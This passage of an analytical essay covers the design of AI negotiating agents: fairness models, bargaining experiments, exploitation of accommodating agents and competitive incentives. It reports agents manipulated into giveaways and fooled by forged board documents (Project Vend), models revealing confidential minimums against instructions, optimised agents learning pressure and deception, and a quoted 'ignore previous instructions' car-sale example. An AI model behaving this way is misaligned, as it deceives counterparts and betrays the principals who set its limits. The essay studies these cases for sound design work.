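A drawback of a higher cut-off is that agents may have to be more common before people gain by meeting it. Suppose agents refuse any offer below €25, and nobody in the market offers anything yet. A person who raises her offer to €25 gains €75 whenever she meets an agent, but loses €25 whenever she meets a human who would have accepted nothing. She comes out ahead only if more than a quarter of her encounters are with agents. With a cut-off of €50, it would have to be more than half. When agents are rarer than that, the result depends on what people offered and demanded before the agents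 arrived.

The agents' cut-off for accepting offers also needs to be sharp. If one encounter in ten is with an agent and the cut-off, p_c, is 0.25, the fair outcome exists only when the steepness, θ, is above about 50. At a θ of 10, agents accept €20 in 38 percent of cases and €30 in 62 percent, so people gain too little by offering more.

The third outcome may be less of a danger in practice than in the model, where people try only small changes. Someone who jumped from offering €29 to €50 would start reaching deals with all the humans she meets, who make up nine tenths of her encounters, so others would have good reason to copy her.

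### What earlier models and experiments add

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) earlier modelled a group version of the game in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*. One member of a group of ten makes an offer to the other nine, and it passes if at least five accept. When 10 of the population's 100 members were agents that always made and demanded high offers, more than 80 percent of the population did the same in the long run. The agents gave people more fair players to copy and made low offers fail more often. They both made offers and responded to them, so we can't tell from this result which role mattered more. Santos and colleagues set β to 1, a value at which Song and colleagues also needed only a few agents.

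Santos and colleagues also ran an online experiment, with 400 people and no agents, to test how offers change when a proposer needs more people to accept. In groups of ten, the average offer rose from 26.5 percent when one acceptance was enough to 35.4 percent when all nine receivers had to accept. This supports the idea that people offer more when refusal is more likely.

Fairness may rise suddenly rather than steadily as fair agents become more common. *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes a model in which some players sometimes act fairly regardless of payoff. Fairness in that model jumps abruptly, and the level it reaches depends on where the population started. A small trial might therefore show almost no effect even if a larger one would succeed.

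The closest laboratory test is much older than today's AI agents. Winter and Zamir (2005), in *An experiment with ultimatum bargaining in a changing environment*, mixed people with simple computer programs that never changed their strategies. In the sessions that Zamir describes, people kept the same role for 50 or 70 rounds and met a randomly chosen person or program in each. Fair programs offered 46 to 49 points out of 100 and refused offers below a threshold in the same range. Tough programs did the same with much lower numbers. The human proposers' average offers changed as follows:

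| Programs in the session | People | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| None | 20 | 43.1 | 42.1 |
| Fair (46–49) | 12 | 42.9 | 46.5 |
| Fair (46–49) | 18 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Tough (23–26) | 12 | 47.4 | 32.2 |
| Tough (23–26) | 20 | 38.1 | 32.7 |
| Very tough (13–16) | 12 | 45.5 | 35.1 |
| Very tough (13–16) | 20 | 40.2 | 28.9 |

The experiment shows that fixed programs can change what people offer, as the models predict, but it gives less support to their numerical predictions. Programs made up about 40 percent of the players in the fair sessions, far more than the single agent or the 10 percent in some of the models. People also began close to an even split, so the fair programs strengthened an existing habit. The tough programs had a larger effect, which suggests that agents willing to accept bad offers could do more harm than fair agents do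 good.

Each session had programs in both roles, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two roles. Zamir thinks human proposers reacted mainly to what the programs accepted. He also describes a weaker, indirect effect in which low offers from programs taught human receivers to accept less. His explanation fits Song and colleagues' conclusion about refusal, but nobody has tested it by putting fair programs in only one role.

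In a second experiment that Zamir describes, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir let human proposers offer either an equal split or 20 percent. Receivers refused 40.6 percent of the unequal offers when proposers saw the response immediately, but only 22.5 percent when proposers learned of it after the game. Proposers who saw a refusal were more likely to switch to an equal split. But equal offers were more common when responses were hidden until the end, perhaps because those proposers couldn't learn during the game how often receivers would accept 20 percent.

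Offering 20 percent earns a proposer less on average than an equal split once receivers refuse it more than 37.5 percent of the time. People exceeded that rate without agents when proposers could see their refusals. Where people refused only 22.5 percent of the time, adding about 25 refusing agents for every 100 people would raise the overall rate to that threshold. This is a rough estimate from small laboratory groups, but it suggests that a market of real people may need far fewer agents than one in which everybody accepts €10.

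Human receivers may keep refusing low offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue that the payoffs in the ultimatum game make receivers less consistent learners than proposers, so learning need not end in minimal offers. A receiver who refuses €10 out of €100 loses €10, while the proposer loses €90. Song and colleagues used the same copying strength for both roles, which may exaggerate how quickly human receivers give in.

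The evidence on modern agents comes from social dilemmas, a different kind of game in which each player can gain at the other's expense. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played these games and could talk with LLM agents. People usually cooperate less with machines than with humans, but the agents with a fair persona drew as much cooperation as a human partner. Selfish and purely cooperative agents did not. People evidently respond to fairness in an LLM agent, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would raise their offers if such an agent refused them.

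### Choosing a role for the agent

Before using any of these numbers, a designer should check how well the models' assumptions fit her market. People in the models copy whoever earns more, but laptop buyers seldom know what others paid. Sellers could still learn from refusals, because they see their own sales fail. The fixed roles in Song and colleagues' model suit shops and their customers better than a second-hand marketplace, where the same person may buy one week and sell the next.

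The models also give some agents an unusual ability to judge the lowest offer a person will accept. Agents in Song and colleagues' third design always know this minimum, and Cimpeanu and Stewart's agents estimate it. Real agents would make mistakes, and people could exploit them by pretending to have a higher minimum. Agents that only refuse low offers don't need this ability, but they do need a reliable figure for the surplus.

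Whether proposers can recognise agents matters even more. In the models, proposers don't make separate offers to humans and agents. If a seller can recognise a buyer's agent, it can offer €50 to the agent and €10 to everyone else, and the agents' refusals then protect only their owners. Agents that refuse low offers therefore need to use the same channels as ordinary buyers, which may conflict with rules that require agents to identify themselves. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether people refuse low offers from computers more or less often than low offers from humans.

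A rule to offer €50 is still useful for a seller's agent. Every buyer who meets the agent gets €50 from the first day, however timid she is, even if nobody copies anyone else. But the designer shouldn't count on the rule to change what other sellers offer.

To change other sellers' offers, enough buyers' agents have to refuse offers that fall short of a clear cut-off. An owner loses a deal each time her agent refuses, while the better offers that follow benefit all buyers, so owners have a reason to leave the refusing to others. The designer could let owners override a refusal when they need the deal, but should then count only the refusals that stand when estimating how many agents the market needs.

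## Making agents accommodating without making them easy to exploit

A seller's agent that offers every buyer half of the surplus treats a student who needs a laptop by Monday the same as a dealer who wants twenty laptops to resell. An accommodating agent can give the student better terms, but the dealer can pose as a student to get them. He would then be an *exploiter*, someone who takes advantage of a rule meant to protect other people.

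### What the designer has to decide

The designer first decides how much the agent should concede. An agent that could hold out for €60 of the €100 surplus might settle for €40, at a price of €440. She then chooses who should benefit, such as every human buyer or only people with a weak fallback. Since a private seller such as Robb would pay for each concession himself, it makes sense to reserve accommodation for agents that work for firms.

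She also has to decide what counts as evidence that a buyer qualifies. The agent might accept the buyer's word or ask for a document. The agent also needs a *floor*, the minimum surplus it must keep for its principal. With a floor of €30, it never sells the laptop for less than €430, even though the seller would still gain at €401.

Language models often concede even though nobody has made any of these choices. This tendency has no set size or limit, and it probably rewards persistence. A buyer who asks for a discount ten times will tend to get more than one who is too shy to ask, and the shy buyer is more likely to need protection.

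### Models that concede by accident

The usual explanation for this tendency is that developers train models by rewarding answers that people like, and people like politeness and cooperation. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that sellers' agents built on such models therefore make concessions when they should be finding out which buyers would pay more.

The tendency varies by model. In a simulated sale in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted to $225,000, the seller's minimum, whichever side they were on. Several models revealed the seller's minimum early, against their instructions. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini drifted to that minimum even though it was more rigid in its concessions than people were, so rigidity doesn't guarantee a good price.

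Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with two language models and with Bayesian agents, programs written for this one game that update their estimates of the other players' values after every trade. Three players each held ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns to propose swaps, nine in total. With three colours, the results were as follows:

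| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Chips offered per chip requested (accepted trades) | Proposer's gain per accepted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

Qian and colleagues read a ratio near 1 as a sign of fairness. The measure is rough because two chips can differ in value, but it shows that people and GPT-4o reached almost the same total in different ways. People swapped roughly one chip for one. GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it asked for, which did little harm because its partners were equally generous copies of itself. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused.

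Qian and colleagues warn that people who realise they are bargaining with a model that concedes may rationally become more aggressive. They add that very demanding agents could weaken people's habits of fairness. Both warnings are conjectures, since no group in the experiment mixed people with AI. The models also date from 2024.

Later models can still be soft negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers' agents against a simulated seller who begged for a better price. GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning, closed 86 percent of deals and scored 0.40 on the study's measure of how much it gained by bargaining. A much smaller model trained on the financial result scored 0.70 but closed only 77 percent. Training can thus remove much of the unplanned softness, but some deals are lost. A designer who wants an accommodating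 agent then has to add the concessions deliberately, and can choose who gets them.

### How people treat an AI opponent

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with AI. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka played ten rounds each, and in every round two players had 100 points to divide. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused, she made a counter-offer, and if that failed too, the first player made a last offer. Delay reduced the value of the points. Points agreed at the second stage were worth 60 percent of face value to the first player and only 40 percent to the second, so moving first was an advantage.

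A third of the participants played each other, and a third played GPT-5.4. The rest also played GPT-5.4, but under a payment rule that could turn an AI agent's points into money for a participant.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Even splits among 130 opening offers | How often people accepted opening offers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
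| AI whose points could pay a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. They had little to gain by offering much less, because GPT-5.4 often refused low offers. When Fu and colleagues separately tested its response to every possible offer, it accepted an offer of 30 in 62 percent of cases and one of 38 in 98 percent. After a refusal, it usually offered the human 60 points, which were worth 36 by then. An opening offer of 30 would therefore earn a person about 57 points on average, while an offer of 38 would earn about 61. An agent that reliably refuses low offers can be generous about higher ones without encouraging people to demand more.

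The human beneficiary changed how people responded to offers but not how much they offered. However, participants knew only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted low offers out of self-interest. If the effect is real, it is a risk for buyers, because an agent that mentions the family behind the shop might persuade them to accept worse terms. The same message might not lead people who make low offers to raise them.

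Older experiments show more open exploitation. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played simple games once, against either another person or an AI that imitated human choices. In one game, the first player could trust the second to choose between 70 points for each of them and 100 points for the second player with nothing for the first. As second players, 75 percent of participants chose the equal split when the first player was a human, but only 34 percent did when it was an AI, although participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human.

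In another game, where the partner's trust could only be an act of kindness, 43 percent of people returned the kindness when their partner was human, compared with 22 percent when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported less guilt. In the trust game, telling participants that the AI earned money for an institution didn't stop people from exploiting it.

None of these games involved haggling, and taking advantage required only one choice, so the percentages probably overstate what would happen in a market. In another game, where participants would have earned less by betraying a cooperative partner, they cooperated with the AI about as often as with humans (80 and 86 percent, not a statistically significant difference). People exploited the AI when it paid, and seemed to have no separate wish to beat it. Karpus and colleagues caution that if companies and legislators announce that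 AI will be benevolent by default, people may find AI easier to exploit.

### Customers who talked an agent into discounts

Project Vend showed that customers who can keep asking an AI agent for concessions may get them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a version of the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give some items away, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount because they worked there, Claude announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

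Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop used newer models and had a second AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks the manager shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. It suspects that training the model to be helpful caused many of the problems in both phases.

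Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the shop in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent could spend at most $80 per purchase, but the reporters still got it to give away its entire stock. To Vima reports that forged company documents later convinced the manager that a board had suspended its authority, after which everything was free again. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), covers three weeks of operation.

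The customers in all these trials were Anthropic staff having fun or reporters testing the system, so we can't estimate from them what share of ordinary shoppers would behave this way. Still, the trials show how much a single determined customer can take when the only limit is the model's own judgement.

### How many exploiters an accommodating agent can afford

Suppose a tough agent demands €60 of the surplus and closes 60 percent of its deals. It earns €36 per negotiation on average. An accommodating agent keeps only €40, and every ordinary buyer accepts. Exploiters, however, talk it down to €10. If *e* is the share of exploiters among buyers, the accommodating agent earns

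40(1 − *e*) + 10*e* = 40 − 30*e*

This is less than €36 once *e* is above 4/30, or 13.3 percent. With a floor *F*, exploiters can't push the agent's gain below *F*, and the threshold becomes

*e** = (40 − 36) / (40 − *F*)

| Least the agent keeps | Lowest price | Share of exploiters at which it falls behind the tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €410 | 13.3% |
| €20 | €420 | 20% |
| €30 | €430 | 40% |
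| €36 | €436 | Never |

Ordinary buyers gain much more than the seller does. The tough agent leaves them €40 in 60 percent of negotiations, an average of €24 per negotiation, while the accommodating agent always leaves them €60.

The threshold is sensitive to how often the tough agent closes a deal. If it closes a deal in 65 percent of negotiations instead of 60, it earns an average of €39, and the accommodating agent falls behind once exploiters exceed 3.3 percent of counterparts, or 10 percent if its floor is raised to €30. A designer should measure this closing rate before estimating the number of exploiters, and should also compare the accommodating agent with intermediate strategies. An agent that demands €50 and closes a deal in 90 percent of negotiations earns an average of €45, which is €5 more than the accommodating agent earns even when nobody exploits it.

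The share of exploiters also depends on how much they can gain. If the agent's minimum is €10, an exploiter gets €90 and an honest buyer gets €60. Raising the minimum to €30 cuts the exploiter's advantage from €30 to €10. That should reduce the number of people who try, since participants in Karpus and colleagues' study exploited the AI only when they gained from it. If 66 percent of people took advantage, as in the trust game, the minimum would have to be about €34 for the accommodating agent to match the tough one.

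### What the safeguards cost honest people

A floor does not hurt most honest buyers, because they never ask for less. But an honest buyer who can pay at most €420 gets no laptop if the floor is €30, although a sale would have created €20 of surplus. Lowering the floor for people like her helps only if the agent can recognise them, and exploiters will try to copy any sign it relies on.

The floor also has to hold when the conversation goes badly. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) presents a system in which fixed rules calculate every number and the language model only writes the messages, so a buyer who wins over the model still can't change the price. Project Vend's manager offered much weaker protection because it was another language model that customers' stories could influence. Fixed rules still depend on their inputs. If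 a forged invoice can change a laptop's recorded cost, it can also change the floor, so the figures should come from records that customers can't edit.

A *concession budget* limits the total the agent may give away. Suppose the agent has 100 negotiations a week. It would earn €4,000 at €40 each, while the tough agent would earn €3,600. If it may give up at most €400 a week beyond its usual terms, and buyers who don't get an extra discount still pay €440, it will earn at least as much as the tough agent however many exploiters arrive.

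The budget must count refunds, credits and free delivery as well as discounts, or the losses will shift to whatever it leaves out, as they did at Anthropic's shop. Its main drawback is that thirteen exploiters who each take €30 use up almost all of it. If they come on Monday, a buyer in real need on Thursday gets nothing extra. Dividing the budget by day helps a little, and limiting how much each customer can get helps more, though that requires the agent to identify customers.

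*Conditional generosity* means that the agent gives extra only to buyers who behave in a certain way. The idea has some support from the experiment in which people cooperated more with fair LLM agents than with purely cooperative ones. But the condition is hard to choose. An agent that concedes only when the buyer does would reward an exploiter who opens at €401 and climbs slowly to €430, but give nothing to an honest buyer who immediately offers all she has, €430.

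Detecting exploiters from their messages has a similar problem. Suppose 10 of 100 buyers are exploiters, and a detector flags nine of them but also 10 percent of the 90 honest buyers, so half of the 18 people it flags are honest. If the tough agent takes over for everyone flagged, the seller earns €198 more than with no safeguard, and the nine honest buyers together lose €324. With a floor of €30, the seller would earn €200 more and honest buyers would lose nothing, provided they can pay €430.

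Documents such as a student card or a competitor's binding offer are more reliable than a person's tone or a sad story because they are harder to fake. But people with urgent needs may not have the right papers, and the seller gains information about buyers that it could use in later sales. The designer can reduce this second risk by having an independent service confirm only that a buyer qualifies. Every extra step will still put off some of the people it is supposed to help. In Anthropic's shop, mandatory checks made prices more realistic, but they also raised prices and made waits longer.

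### Checking whether the buyer is a person

Another firm's agent is not entitled to accommodation, and it may be much better at obtaining it. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers' agents optimised only for a high price learned to use psychological pressure and mild deception, partly because optimisation found these tactics more easily than honest ones. A dealer's buying agent optimised for low prices could develop the same habits. Bianchi and colleagues, cited in the freight study, found that models could improve their results by 20 percent with tactics such as pretending to be desperate.

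Asking for proof that the counterparty is human is an imperfect safeguard. An identity document or an established account can't establish who is writing the messages, only that a person opened the account. A live call is better evidence, but a dealer can pay someone to take part. The check would also exclude people who use their own agents, including those who rely on software because of a disability or poor command of the language, even though they are as entitled to protection as people who type for themselves.

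It is therefore better to check whom the buyer's side represents. An agent could present a credential that links it to one private person, and the seller could give that person accommodating terms for, say, one laptop a year. A dealer could still borrow other people's credentials, but he would need a new person for every laptop. If he paid each person €15, buying at €430 and reselling at €450 would leave him only €5. No field evidence shows how well this check would work with bargaining agents, so a designer should not rely on it alone.

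The check should be stricter for products that are easier to resell. Some Anthropic employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price, and they could easily have resold them at a profit. A laptop is somewhat harder to resell, and a repair of the buyer's own laptop can't be resold at all. For repairs, a floor and a simple declaration may be enough, which would spare honest customers most of the trouble of proving who they are.

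### When the agent can't change its terms

Revision caps make exploitation last longer. If someone finds a weakness and the agent's policy stays frozen for another four weeks, everyone who hears about the weakness can use it until the freeze ends. A one-way limit can make this worse, because the agent can't withdraw a mistaken concession until the next permitted change.

Suppose the accommodating agent has 100 negotiations a week, and the number of exploiters doubles from 5 in the first week to 40 in the fourth. Over the four weeks, the results would be:

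| Agent | Seller's total gain |
|---|---|
| Tough agent | €14,400 |
| Accommodating, exploiters leave it €10 | €13,750 |
| Accommodating, floor of €30 | €15,250 |
| Accommodating, exploiters leave it €10, extra concessions stop after two weeks | €15,550 |

In this example, a floor alone makes the freeze tolerable. But a designer can't foresee every weakness, and a software fault might bypass the floor, so the cap needs an emergency exception. Project Vend's overseers had to step in when the shopkeeper mistook a vote on the AI manager's name for a vote on who should hold the job and announced that an employee had won. They gave the job to the AI manager they had already chosen.

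Sellers could misuse the exception by declaring an emergency whenever they want higher prices. To prevent this, the rule should set the emergency terms in advance. For the laptop seller, these would be the ordinary price of €440 with no extra concessions. The seller would then gain from declaring an emergency only if buyers had been paying less than that, and most honest buyers would pay the same as before.

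The trigger should be a number that an outsider can recalculate, such as more than one in ten sales in a week falling below €440. A wave of layoffs in the area could also push the share of such sales above that level, so a person should review the cases before the extra concessions stop for more than a day or two. The operator should announce the change and let buyers keep prices they have already agreed, except where they obtained them by fraud. It should also fix the weakness by the next permitted revision. If the exception could be renewed indefinitely, the seller would have no reason to repair the agent, and buyers with the weakest fallbacks would permanently lose the terms the designer meant for them.

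## Keeping developers from abandoning the rules under competition

A seller pays for an agent to get good prices, but a rule that protects buyers makes the agent accept lower ones. If the agent could sell laptops for €460 and the rule holds it to €450, the seller loses €10 on every sale that would have gone through at the higher price. The developer of the underlying model has a similar problem because the seller is its customer, and it may lose business to developers whose models bargain harder. So even firms that consider a rule fair have a reason to drop it.

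### Why owners choose tougher agents than they would be themselves

Economists call it *strategic delegation* when someone deliberately picks an agent whose aims differ from their own. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that committing to ignore one's immediate interest can be advantageous.

Suppose a laptop seller who bargains in person would rather take €440 than lose a sale, and buyers know it. A buyer who holds out for €440 will get it. If the seller instead sends an agent that can't go below €460, the buyer's best response is to pay €460, so the seller gains €20 by using an agent that concedes less than he would.

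This works only if buyers believe that the limit is final. A seller can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so one message from the agent proves little, but thousands of identical refusals are convincing. It also fails if the buyer commits to a limit of her own. If her agent can't pay more than €440, there is no sale and the €100 surplus is lost.

The same mechanism can help a fair rule. Once buyers know that an agent always charges €450, they have no reason to hold out for €430. So the seller has some reason to want a public fixed-split rule, although he would do better with a public price of €460 if buyers still accepted it.

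Competition between sellers gives owners another reason to choose agents unlike themselves. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models owners who write pay contracts for their managers before the managers compete with each other. When firms compete over how much to sell, each owner rewards the manager for selling more than would maximise profit, because a rival that expects this will sell less.

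For example, suppose two shops pay €400 per laptop, and the market price is €700 minus €1 for every laptop the two shops sell that month. Each owner can use an agent that maximises profit or one that oversells, acting as if a laptop cost only €340. The monthly profits are as follows (shop A's first):

| | Shop B's agent maximises profit | Shop B's agent oversells |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A's agent maximises profit** | €10,000, €10,000 | €6,400, €11,200 |
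| **Shop A's agent oversells** | €11,200, €6,400 | €7,200, €7,200 |

Each owner earns more with the overselling agent, whatever the other does, so both choose it and both earn less than if neither had. Buyers benefit because the price falls from €500 to €460. When firms with differentiated products compete on price, owners instead make their managers less eager to sell, so prices rise and buyers lose.

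An agent that is aggressive toward rival sellers may therefore be good for buyers, and a regulator should worry mainly about agents that are aggressive toward buyers. In the model where firms compete over quantity, Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort incentives more when the firms' costs move together, as with two shops that use the same wholesaler, and less when costs are uncertain.

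### What a stronger agent gains

Theory explains why a seller might want a tougher agent, but not how much that agent would earn. The best evidence on earnings comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings and haggled on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

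Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which one only after completing a survey.

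For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for the same seller to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

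Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more, if anything.

A seller may therefore gain little by just making a prompt sound tougher, so a ban on aggressive instructions would be easy to follow but wouldn't protect buyers much. Specific terms in a prompt may matter more. The asking price accounted for most of the $6, and in Liang and Xu's experiment the patience that prompts assigned to each side strongly affected the split. Anthropic also mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which prompting affected how well agents performed. A seller can also gain an advantage without changing the prompt by switching to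 a stronger model, and buyers who don't notice the difference won't complain.

All the negotiations were between agents, so the results can't show how much a stronger model would gain from a person who writes her own messages. The participants were volunteers who traded mostly cheap items with colleagues. One asked for a friendly agent because he didn't want his co-workers to see him as a haggler. Firms that bargain with strangers would have less reason to bargain gently.

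### How long two firms can keep each other restrained

Suppose two firms sell laptops through agents, and each can keep a protective rule or drop it. Their monthly profits, in thousands of euros, might look like this (firm A's first):

| | Firm B keeps the rule | Firm B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the rule** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Firm A drops the rule** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. In any single month, a firm earns 2 more by dropping the rule, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore drop it and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had kept it.

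A firm that is the only one to keep the rule does worst, with a payoff of 2. Anthropic dropped a comparable one-sided restraint in February 2026, its pledge to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Firms that compete month after month can do better, because each can threaten to drop the rule permanently if the other does. Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor* δ, which is how much a firm values a euro next month compared with a euro now. If both firms keep the rule forever, each gets a total value of 5 / (1 − δ). A firm that drops it gets 7 in the first month and 4 in every later month. Keeping the rule is at least as good if

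5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Most firms are much more patient than that, since it would mean valuing next month's euro at only 67 cents.

Slow discovery is a more serious problem. If the other firm needs *L* months to find out, the defector earns 7 in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ 2/3

With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, δ^L is 0.70 after seven months and 0.66 after eight. The firms can therefore sustain the rule if they discover defection within about seven months. How quickly they discover it depends on how well anyone can test the agents.

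A monthly factor of 0.95 is low for an established business, because it makes a euro in a year's time worth only 54 cents today. But the factor also reflects the chance that the present market will not last. If a firm discounts future money by 1 percent a month and sees a 4 percent chance each month that a new model or competitor will upend the market, its factor is about 0.95. Rapid change in AI lowers the factor and so makes restraint harder to sustain. The firms could tolerate a delay of 40 months at 0.99, but only three months at 0.90.

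The threat also works only because the firms earn less when both are tough, for example because more negotiations fail. If tough agents took more money from buyers and both firms earned 6, neither would want mutual restraint, and buyers would need outside protection. Even when the threat is credible, carrying it out hurts buyers, since the second firm's customers lose their protection too. Competitors who agree directly on what to charge may also break competition law, even if they mean to help buyers, so it is safer for a regulator or marketplace to set the rule.

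### What developers ask of their own models

A developer could build the protection into its model so that sellers using the model couldn't drop the protection to gain an advantage over each other. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how their models should behave, which give some idea of how much protection of this kind the companies are willing to build in.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) distinguishes between Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, and other people whose interests it should still consider. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. As the laptop seller's agent, Claude therefore shouldn't invent a customer offering €440, but it doesn't have to settle for €450 if the buyer would pay €460.

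A buyer may have more protection if she counts as a *user*, Anthropic's term for someone who talks to Claude directly through a company's product. In a shop's own chat window, the buyer would be a user and the seller would be the *operator*, the company that sets Claude up, so both would be principals. According to the forum post *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, operators may restrict how Claude helps users but may not use it to work against them, and Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency.

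If the same buyer writes through a marketplace, and the seller's software passes her messages to Claude as information, she is probably just the other party, so her protection could depend on a technical detail she can't see. Either way, Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and a minimum price clearly has one.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it accepts that rules make more sense in some situations, including when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Bargaining fits that description well, as customers showed when they talked Claude into discounts at the office shop.

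OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models a good deal of freedom. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks their instructions above those of users, so a seller's instructions outrank those of a buyer in the shop's chat window. In one example, a customer tells a car-sales bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the correct response is to refuse.

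OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing goals that don't follow from their instructions, including acting as enforcers of morality. A model that decided on its own to give every buyer half the surplus would seem to break this rule, so the seller or OpenAI would have to ask for the even split. Sellers' freedom is still limited, because OpenAI says it will not allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and the Model Spec has a separate section on not lying.

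According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Model Spec again in August 2026. The main changes it lists concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, and none mentions negotiation.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the Model Spec prohibits this. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to training that rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. Similarly, a seller who retrains an agent to increase profit per sale could make it less likely to follow a fairness rule without deciding to abandon the rule.

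### What could make restraint pay

In the game with two firms, the temptation comes from the 7 that a lone defector earns. If a lone defector earns *T* instead, the condition for keeping the rule is

δ^L ≥ (T − 5) / (T − 4)

Reducing *T* from 7 to 6 lowers the right-hand side from two thirds to one half. With a discount factor of 0.95, the firms could then tolerate a delay of 13 months instead of 7. If *T* is 5 or less, a firm gains nothing by defecting alone, however long the defection goes undiscovered.

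Customers could lower *T* by leaving firms whose agents treat them badly. OpenAI relies on similar pressure when it gives businesses broad latitude, trusting that those that restrict users too much will be less competitive. But customers can punish a firm only if they know they got a poor deal, and participants in Project Deal showed little sign of knowing when they had.

Publishing the average share of the surplus that each seller's agent leaves to buyers would make the difference visible. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for information about how agents perform, but also expect people to worry that developers will game the benchmarks. It is unclear how many buyers would choose a shop based on this figure, especially if another shop's opening price looked lower.

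A marketplace can go further and admit only agents that follow the rule, so that no seller there can be a lone defector. It may have its own reasons for doing so. Suppose it charges sellers 2 percent of the price of each completed sale, and the three agents from the earlier comparison of tough and accommodating strategies each conduct 100 negotiations:

| Seller's agent | Sales | Price | Seller's gain after fees | Marketplace's fees |
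|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands €60 of the surplus | 60 | €460 | €3,048 | €552 |
| Demands €50 | 90 | €450 | €3,690 | €810 |
| Settles for €40 | 100 | €440 | €3,120 | €880 |

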